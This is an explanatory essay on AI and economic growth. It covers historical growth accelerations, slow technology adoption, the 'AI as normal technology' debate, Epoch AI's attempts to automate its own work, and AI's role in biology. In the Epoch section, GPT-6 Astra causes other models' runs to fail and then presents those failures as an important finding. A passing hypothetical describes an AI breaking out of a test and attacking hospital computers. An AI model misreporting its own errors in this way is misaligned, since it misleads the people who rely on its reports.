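A reply in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* defends simple models by arguing that people often forecast better, at least for the immediate future, when they ignore the particulars of a case. Explosive growth would be far outside the range of all past data, where simple models have no such record.

### Clancy's test

Clancy accepts that growth sped up about fifteenfold in Britain but thinks the comparison with a tenfold acceleration today is misleading. Single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer today. People in 1700 had therefore often lived through a year of growth at the rate that later became normal, while hardly anyone in a rich country today has lived through a year of 20% growth.

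This is largely because average growth used to be so low. Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, and one good harvest could lift a farming economy by more than that. Suppose that annual growth in both periods followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Growth would then have exceeded 0.7% in about 42% of medieval years. With an average of 2%, it would exceed 20%, also ten times the average, about once in a billion years. Real economies have more extreme years than a bell curve implies, but the contrast would remain even after a large correction for this.

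Clancy then measures the acceleration itself against year-to-year variation, dividing the rise in British growth, about 0.95 percentage points, by the standard deviation of annual growth at the time. Multiplying the result by today's standard deviation gives a comparable rise for a modern economy. If growth were as variable now as it was then, a country growing at 2% would speed up to 2.95%. With the actual figures, Clancy gets about 2.8% for the leading economies. That would be a historic change, since people would be four times as rich after 50 years instead of 2.7 times, but it is far below 20%.

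Research on productivity gives another reason to distrust ratios. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, has tended to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. An economy that gains two units a year grows by 2% when it produces 100 units and by only 1% when it produces 200. On this view, the question is whether the yearly gain can increase, and Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it did around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

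A defender of the tenfold argument can reply that a rule based on percentage points would have failed in the one case that matters, the Industrial Revolution. An economist in 1650 who looked for the largest lasting rise in growth on record would have found a few hundredths of a point and ruled out the full-point rise that followed. This reply is weaker against Clancy's measure, because a one-point rise was small compared with the ordinary swings of a farming economy.

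The 2.8% figure is based on the size of annual swings before industry, which may be the wrong unit for measuring sustained growth. Those swings came mostly from weather, disease and war, and a good year usually gave way to a bad one, while sustained growth had other causes. A medieval farmer had seen many years of 1% growth but had never heard of a century of it, which Smith and Ricardo thought impossible. Measuring variation between half-centuries instead of years might give a higher or lower figure, depending on how completely good and bad years cancelled out in each era.

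Clancy's calculation seriously weakens the claim that 20% growth would be unremarkable given history, but it cannot rule out such growth because it contains no information about what AI can do.

### Steam came slowly

The British acceleration was also gradual. Growth took about two centuries to rise from 0.07% to 1.02%, and historians have tended to revise their estimates of early growth downward. According to Wrigley (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts concluded that the spurt earlier scholars had found after about 1785 was an illusion. Output per person was growing no faster at the end of the 18th century than at its beginning, and even total output grew only moderately faster before the 1830s.

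Crafts later estimated steam's contribution separately. Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, and its largest effect came about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines used so much coal that they were economical mainly for pumping out mines, and many mills kept their water wheels. The big gains came only with high-pressure engines, which were cheaper to run and made railways and steamships far more useful. Factory owners were also slow to make good use of electric motors.

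Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a faster change than some other histories do. In Clark's account, efficiency growth in England rose from close to zero to nearly 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. Clark calls this the blink of an eye, which is fair in a history that covers thousands of years, but 50 years is longer than most working lives. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a reasonable precedent for a large acceleration in growth, but a poor precedent for a sudden one. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth tenfold within ten or fifteen years needs a separate reason to think that adoption will be much faster this time.

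### Harder ideas and more researchers

Growth has not sped up in the leading economies since the late 19th century, even though the number of researchers has multiplied. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues explained why in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Steady growth has required an ever larger research effort. In the United States as a whole, research productivity, the growth that each researcher contributes, has been halving about every 13 years. Sustaining Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

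Accelerating growth tenfold, to 20%, would require ten times the research effort immediately. If ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, research productivity would also fall ten times as fast, halving about every 16 months. Research effort would then have to double that often just to hold growth at 20%, which no human population can do.

AI systems might make growth accelerate, because people can make more of them as the economy grows. *What if we could automate invention?* (Clancy, 2026) illustrates this with a staircase on which each step multiplies the energy a civilisation uses by ten and takes twice as much inventing as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, progress is steady, at one step a century. If robots do the inventing, progress accelerates, because an economy with ten times the energy can build ten times as many robots.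 Each step then takes a fifth as long as the one before, so if the first takes 100 years, the next three take 20 years, 4 years and less than a year, and the whole infinite staircase takes 125 years.

This result holds only if machines do all of the inventing. Clancy takes the point from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If some essential part of research still needs people, that part limits the pace of research, and growth stays steady however fast the rest becomes. Aghion and colleagues also describe AI as the latest step in two centuries of automation that included the spinning jenny, electricity and computer chips. Growth was steady for most of that time, so automating more tasks does not by itself make growth accelerate.

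The reply to Bloom and colleagues is therefore sound in principle but depends on a condition that nobody has yet met. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI can already do a good deal of the research in one field. But AI research is an unusually easy case because its experiments run on computers. A new battery or drug also has to pass physical tests, which take time however many researchers there are.

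### The economists' letter

In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

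The letter is less than a hundred words long and contains no growth forecast. It says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" bring the transformation, which is why Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's economic effects is modest, could sign it. The letter uses the Industrial Revolution to indicate how much there is to prepare for. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argues that preparation is urgent because steam, electricity and computers "each gave societies decades to adapt", while AI may give them only a few years. His claim about the earlier technologies has good historical support, particularly in Crafts's work on steam, but his claim about AI is a forecast that those cases cannot confirm.

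The signatories also mention large-scale job losses, and the Industrial Revolution is a grim precedent for workers. Wright (2026), in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, notes that enthusiasts who make this comparison usually leave out its dark side. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) reports the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the 19th century, so someone who started work in 1800 could have spent a whole working life without much of a rise. Wages eventually rose partly because industry created new kinds of work, for engineers, machine technicians and later telephone operators.

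Growth figures alone would not show a repetition of this. The economist Diane Coyle points out in Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that one of Anthropic's economic scenarios combines growth of 15.4% a year with unemployment that reaches 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work. Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the month before the letter, in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three gains.

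### What one acceleration can prove

Economic growth has sped up tenfold before, so it is wrong to say that it never can. But one case is not enough to estimate how likely another is, and Halperin shows how much a forecast then depends on which period of history the forecaster starts from. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in the last 150 years without lifting American growth above its usual 2%, but over the last million years the doubling time of the world economy fell from about 100,000 years to 35. Both descriptions are accurate, and collecting more data of the same kind will not resolve which one to use.

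The post *Explosive growth from substitution* tries to identify what drove the Industrial Revolution and asks how far the same mechanism is at work now. Growth took off when producers found substitutes for land, the input that had limited them, and AI might similarly provide a substitute for labour. This causal argument is more useful than the tenfold ratio because others can test it by looking for work that AI still cannot do and checking whether it delays the rest.

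Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. In Allen's account, British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers paid for themselves. *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026) reports that English farmers adopted labour-saving technology when war made workers scarce, which partly fits Allen's account. If the Industrial Revolution depended on local prices and wars, it could have happened much later or somewhere else, which weakens it as a precedent for the claim that another such acceleration is inevitable.

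Moll and Imas, who expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They think it would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the goods that machines make, customers and investors for the extra output, no ruinous AI-driven cyberattacks, and automated research, all at once. Farming illustrates the condition about spending. When it became far more productive, food became cheap and households spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further gains in farming added less and less to total growth. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline than 10% for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

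## How quickly inventions have been adopted

An invention can take a long time to affect economic growth. Watt's steam engine did little for British productivity until engineers had made steam cheaper to run and companies had laid railways. Adoption records cover the period between an invention and its effect on the economy. They are the main evidence for people who expect AI to change society slowly, however fast AI itself improves.

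### The argument from the slowest stage

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that invention, innovation and diffusion move at different speeds, and that the slowest sets the pace of social change.

AI methods can improve quickly, because a laboratory needs little more than researchers, data and computers. Turning a method into a dependable product takes longer, since a model may be capable of a task without doing it reliably. Narayanan's World Bank slides note that AI can pass the bar exam, but that answering exam questions isn't what lawyers do at work. People then have to learn what the product is good for. Finally, organisations, professional rules and laws have to change, and no single user can change them. For example, a drug that AI designs in a week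 still has to go through clinical trials.

If invention takes 2 years, product development 3, learning 5 and reorganisation 20, making invention ten times as fast would shorten the whole process from 30 years to 28.2. Evidence that the later stages were getting much shorter would therefore count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but a new record on an AI test would not.

Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

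Even a widely used technology may bring little benefit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to law and scientific research, where competition is so strong that faster work can feed an arms race. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many briefs, the court won't necessarily decide it any sooner.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has applied similar reasoning to great-power rivalry. According to the summary of his work in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), technological revolutions benefited the country that could spread the technology through its economy, which was not necessarily the country that invented it.

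### The electric factory

The standard example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

In a 19th-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the whole network turned all day however few machines were working, that friction wasted much of the power, and that a breakdown could stop an entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and owners stacked several floors around the engine, according to a retelling of David's work by the History News Network.

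Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Many replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the rest of the system. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw cheap power from a dam upriver, but it still lost power to friction, the shafts still turned when looms were idle, and the looms still had to stand in fixed rows.

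The larger savings required owners to rebuild the factory. They first divided the machines into groups, each with its own short shaft and motor, and later gave every machine a separate motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building with machines arranged in the order of the work. But few owners would scrap a working plant to get one, so much of the delay was the time old buildings and engines took to wear out. Some older plants still used motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s.

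The table shows the spread of electric motors alongside productivity in American manufacturing. The motor shares for 1900 and 1920 come from You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition*, a secondary account, and the other figures come from Devine.

| | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
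| 1899–1900 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919–1920 | about 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of power in American factories rose from a twentieth in 1899 to half in 1919, but few of the benefits had appeared by then. Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year over those two decades, then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s.

The figures fit David's explanation but do not prove it. Output per unit of capital was already falling in the 1880s, when factories had hardly any motors, so the decline cannot be due only to owners buying motors while keeping their old engines. Assembly lines also spread in the 1920s, though separate motors made them easier to lay out.

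### Forty-five years, on average

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with wide variation, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

The average includes poor countries that received a technology long after rich ones, so it is not an estimate of how long American firms take to adopt anything. It also measures when a technology arrives, not how much people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) measures the two separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. A country has a 30-year lag if its adoption curve has the same shape as the leader's but starts 30 years later. If the curve starts on time but stays at half the height, the country uses the technology half as intensively.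 Over two centuries, the lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, while the gap in intensity widened.

For AI, the lag between countries is now close to zero in many places, because anyone with an internet connection and access to the service can use a chatbot on the day it is released. Most of the remaining variation is in how heavily people use AI, which the 45-year average doesn't measure. The starting date is also debatable. American households took more than 60 years to adopt AI if the count starts with the first neural networks of the 1950s, but hardly any time if it starts with the release of ChatGPT.

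### Counting users and counting hours

The argument over AI's adoption began with a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that in August 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and 28% of those with jobs used it at work. Narayanan called the paper a "hype case study". He objected that the 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. According to Fortune (2024), the same paper found that only 24% of workers had used generative AI in the past week, and that it had assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

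Narayanan's slides convert those hours into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which in effect assumes that AI saves a quarter of the time in each assisted hour. That would be a small gain from a technology that 40% of adults had tried, though the top of the range is not small compared with normal American growth of about 2% a year.

Both sides were reading the survey correctly. In a hypothetical office, 100 people each work 40 hours a week. Ten of them use AI for an hour every workday, and another 17 use it for an hour once a week. More than a quarter of the staff are users, but they use AI for only 67 of the office's 4,000 weekly hours, or 1.7%. The number of users can rise at most about fourfold, while assisted hours could rise about sixtyfold. User counts therefore climb early and then level off, when most of the growth in hours may still be to come.

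The office's shares of daily and occasional users match those in the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which covers late 2024. By then, 45% of working-age adults used generative AI, and it assisted between 1% and 7% of work hours. Respondents reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. If AI assisted only 1% of hours, workers would have had to do 2.4 hours' work in each assisted hour, so either the true share was well above 1% or people overestimated their savings. Bick, Blandin and Deming also found that, counting from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product, people took up generative AI faster at work than the personal computer, and faster overall than either the computer or the internet.

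In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) cited data showing that 40% of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years before. It also noted that the internet took around five years to reach adoption levels that AI reached in two. By January 2026, 57% of American adults, or about 149 million people, used generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *57% of US Adults Use Gen AI as Millennials Pull Ahead*. Surveys differ too much in their questions to form a single trend line. A Pew Research Center survey, among the sources for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, found in 2025 that 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, but that question covered only one product.

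Firms appear to have adopted AI much more slowly than their employees. Anthropic's report cites a Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023. The rate can be higher among employees because most firms are small, so a few large ones can account for many of the employees who use AI. An employee may also use a chatbot for email at a firm that has not built AI into anything it sells.

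It also matters what people use the technology for. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) says people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

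Counting the hours that workers spend using AI can also understate how much work it does, and this problem is likely to get worse. If an employee spends five minutes giving a task to an AI agent that then works alone for three hours, the employee will report five minutes in a survey. Anthropic found that about 77% of businesses' use of its models through their own software consisted of handing over whole tasks. As such use spreads, assisted hours could stay low while the work that AI does rises steeply.

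### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

AI can do a lot on tests but does little of the work in most offices. Epoch AI investigated this gap by giving AI models its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

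The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person who knows the subject can catch such a mistake, but checking takes time, even when the work turns out to be fine.

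Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ greatly in how useful they are to an employer.

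The result is less reassuring for human workers than it sounds. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will tend to show AI failing at every task that remains. The best model's score also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, though no task met the standard. If the rounds are comparable, adoption could stay near zero during years of improvement and then rise abruptly when many tasks meet the standard at about the same time.

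AI that meets the standard on tasks may still not replace a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to keep growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

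### Three reasons AI might spread faster

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does not face the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity, partly because it is distributed over networks that already exist. Anthropic adds that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because people who receive a new capability overnight still have to change how they work. They think diffusion is only slightly faster now that people don't have to wait for equipment. They may be underestimating the difference, judging by their own example of electrification. Factory owners waited largely for buildings and engines to wear out, but a firm that reorganises its paperwork around AI doesn't have to. Electrification is therefore a better guide to how fast factories will install robots than to how fast an insurance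 company will change its claims department.

A second objection is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. According to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects highly capable systems to learn on the job, fit themselves to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests that developers could supply any missing skill by paying enough people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings.

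Such systems would speed up much of the work of adaptation that is done in offices, such as rewriting old software or documenting how a department operates. They would help less where the obstacle is not a lack of skill. Engineers understood by the late 1890s why factories should stop running everything from one long shaft, but the large productivity gains came two decades later. American air traffic control, another of the guide's examples, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from not modernising is plain to see. A more intelligent adviser would not have the authority to change that. theahura's recordings could speed up adoption only if employers and workers first accepted the cameras.

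The third objection is that AI companies can use AI internally without waiting for anyone else, because they write their own rules, know their own models and need no customers. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, which suggests that internal use is already having a large effect. Narayanan replied in July that companies should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

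That answer works well for jobs but less well for danger. The guide states as a general principle that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But an AI system that broke out of a test and attacked a hospital's computers would do harm before anybody had adopted it. Adoption data can put limits on forecasts of wages and growth over the next few years, but they don't show what a company's most advanced system could do from inside its own data centre.

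### The essay's predictions after twenty months

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted their predictions to help people tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Their central prediction has held so far, though twenty months is a short time to test a forecast about decades. AI's abilities have advanced very quickly since April 2025, but Epoch AI's staff still do nearly all of their own work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI self-improvement has held up poorly. According to the guide, their essay argued that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, but METR now attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider the point crucial to their thesis.

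They also expected AI to far surpass humans in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, as it has in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of them, since AI has proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Their prediction allows for such an exception, although mathematics is a large one.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower predictions are harder to score. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if AI outperformed individual forecasters, that would not refute the first prediction, because the prediction applies especially to teams with simple software tools. Nobody can ethically run a full test of the second.

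When asked what 2027 would be like, Narayanan and Kapoor said "pretty much like the world in 2025". With a few weeks to go, that is defensible for most office workers but wrong for mathematicians. They judged the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society, and Kokotajlo has accepted the criticism. His record supports their claim that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress, but it is also a reason to be less confident in their own prediction of slow social change.

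### Technologies missing from the record

Slow early adoption is weak evidence about how much a technology will eventually matter. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for decades before it transformed manufacturing, so both people who expect a great deal from AI and people who expect little can cite that delay.

Adoption records are even weaker evidence that a technology is inevitable. Comin and Hobijn could measure how long countries took to adopt a technology only if the countries did adopt it. An invention that people rejected everywhere has no adoption date and is left out of the average, so the data cannot show that every technology is eventually adopted.

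The records also combine unwanted delays with deliberate ones. A factory owner who could not afford a new building and a hospital that will not let software make a diagnosis both appear as slow adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies made those rules and can loosen or tighten them, so they partly decide how quickly medicine adopts new technology.

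## Trials and experiments in biology

Rules and habits slow medicine down, but so does biology. Testing a new drug takes time because cells have to grow and patients have to get better or worse, and changing the law can't remove those delays. Some forecasters nevertheless expect biology to change almost as fast as software. They predict that experts will discover far more, and that many more people will be able to do what only experts can do now.

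In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman expects synthetic biology, the design and construction of new genes and organisms, to become cheap enough for small groups and amateurs. He notes that a benchtop DNA printer costs as little as $25,000. Dario Amodei focuses instead on discovery, predicting in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

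### Which steps intelligence can speed up

Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. He doubts that such AI would transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time. He also doubts that a shortage of data or social obstacles would keep it from contributing much. To find a position in between, he borrows a question from economics and asks what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains nothing from training another pilot.

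Amodei thinks slow experiments and a lack of good data limit progress in biology. Experiments on cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human ones often take years. The data are noisy, and the body's chemistry is so interconnected that researchers can rarely change one thing at a time. He expects AI to get around some of these limits eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

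Amodei bases his figure of 50 to 100 years on an estimate that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. One such tool is CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism that scientists adapted to edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

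Amodei's argument supports some acceleration but only weakly supports a tenfold one. Scientists who make one major discovery get better laboratories and students, so their later successes don't come from skill alone. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity in hindsight, but nobody has counted the bacterial curiosities that would have led nowhere, and telling them apart from CRISPR would have taken experiments. The overall speed-up also depends on how much of biology's progress the tools drive. If they drive half of it and AI speeds up only the tools tenfold, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, giving about 27 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. A tenfold speed-up overall requires everything else to keep pace, and Amodei thinks the rest mostly follows from the tools.

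Amodei's argument about clinical trials is easier to dispute. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a few extra months of survival. The statistics are sound, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, and a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. But those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to wait years for people on the placebo to fall ill, however well the drug worked.

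Amodei still predicts the same amount of progress but has become less clear about when the period of rapid progress starts. In January 2026 he expected a century of progress in a decade. In June, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reported that he agreed biology is a "super messy evolved system" and said he could not be confident. By September he was predicting that AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). Mion also reported that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for gene editing. If that holds up, it is the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on.

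In November, in a video for people considering buying Anthropic's shares, Amodei said that four diseases could stop being major unsolved challenges in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out that his 2024 essay made the timeline conditional on powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease. The two claims are consistent if powerful AI has arrived or is about to, but investors reward confidence. Dataconomy reports that Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, has said that AI cannot shorten clinical trials.

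### Cheap genes and expensive drugs

Optimists about biotechnology often point to the falling cost of reading DNA, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked since 2001. The biotechnologist Rob Carlson has compiled prices for writing DNA. Developing a drug became far more expensive over much of the same period. The drug figures below come from Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University, who include the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years.

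| | Early cost | Later cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one human genome | about $95 million (2001) | about $525 (2022) | 180,000 times cheaper |
| Writing DNA, per base (one "letter") | roughly $10 (around 2000) | under 10 cents (late 2010s) | more than 100 times cheaper |
| Developing one approved drug, in 2013 dollars | $179 million (1970s) | $2.6 billion (2000s to early 2010s) | 14 times dearer |

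Suleyman uses a higher starting figure, $1 billion for a genome in 2003, and calls the resulting millionfold fall a thousand times faster than Moore's Law. Over 19 years, a fall of that size means the cost halved about once a year, only twice as fast as Moore's Law. The factor of a thousand is the ratio between the two totals after 19 years of compounding.

The cost of sequencing a genome also fell unevenly. Between late 2007 and late 2011, it dropped from about $7 million to under $8,000, as laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Over the next decade, it fell only fifteenfold. Anyone who extrapolated the 2007–2011 rate in late 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than $10 by late 2015.

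In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues described the opposite trend in drug development. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. They called this Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" in Moore's Law backwards. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but the cost of developing drugs has not since fallen the way the cost of DNA did.

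Both trends are possible because reading and writing DNA are small parts of making a drug, and most candidate drugs fail. Suppose a company spends $30 million to find each candidate and $100 million to test it in people, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1.3 billion. Making discovery free would cut this only to $1 billion, but raising the success rate to one in five would halve it to $650 million. AI would therefore have to help companies choose better candidates to change the cost of medicine much, whereas cheap DNA has mostly helped them find more.

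The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe made a related objection after Andy Grove, the former head of the chip maker Intel, criticised drug companies in 2007 for lacking the semiconductor industry's urgency. Lowe replied that engineers understand chips because they designed them, while biologists are still working out how evolved bodies function. He later called this mistake the "Andy Grove Fallacy". Amodei accepts Lowe's premise, Buntz reports, but thinks AI differs from earlier engineering tools because it can help make sense of biology's complexity. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who spent three decades on the biology behind the weight-loss drug Wegovy, expects a better understanding of disease to raise the success rate. She also said that people would probably have to listen to Lowe for another ten years.

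### A trial with beginners

Beginners who can buy cheap DNA still need to know what to do with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can help with that. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

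Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring tiny volumes of liquid and keeping human cells alive. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

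AI may still have made a difference, because so few people succeeded in either group that chance could easily have hidden a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

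The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also finished about six days sooner and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the five tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' range includes a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely for beginners in a laboratory.

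Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. This makes sense for skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. During the trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

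Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and set the tasks separately, so even participants who succeeded did not prove that they could carry out a whole project. Developers have also replaced the models several times since the trial. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that newer Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Each target would once have taken a specialist weeks or months. Repeating the trial with current models might well produce different results, especially on the tasks where wrong DNA sequences held participants back.

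### One drug's timetable

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much time AI can save when experts use it. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and its cause is unknown. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein for the drug to block and another to design the molecule. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the company identified the drug candidate in 18 months and completed the first tests in people 30 months after the search began. The table compares these stages with the later ones.

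| Stage | Approximate dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the drug | 2019 to early 2021 | 18 months |
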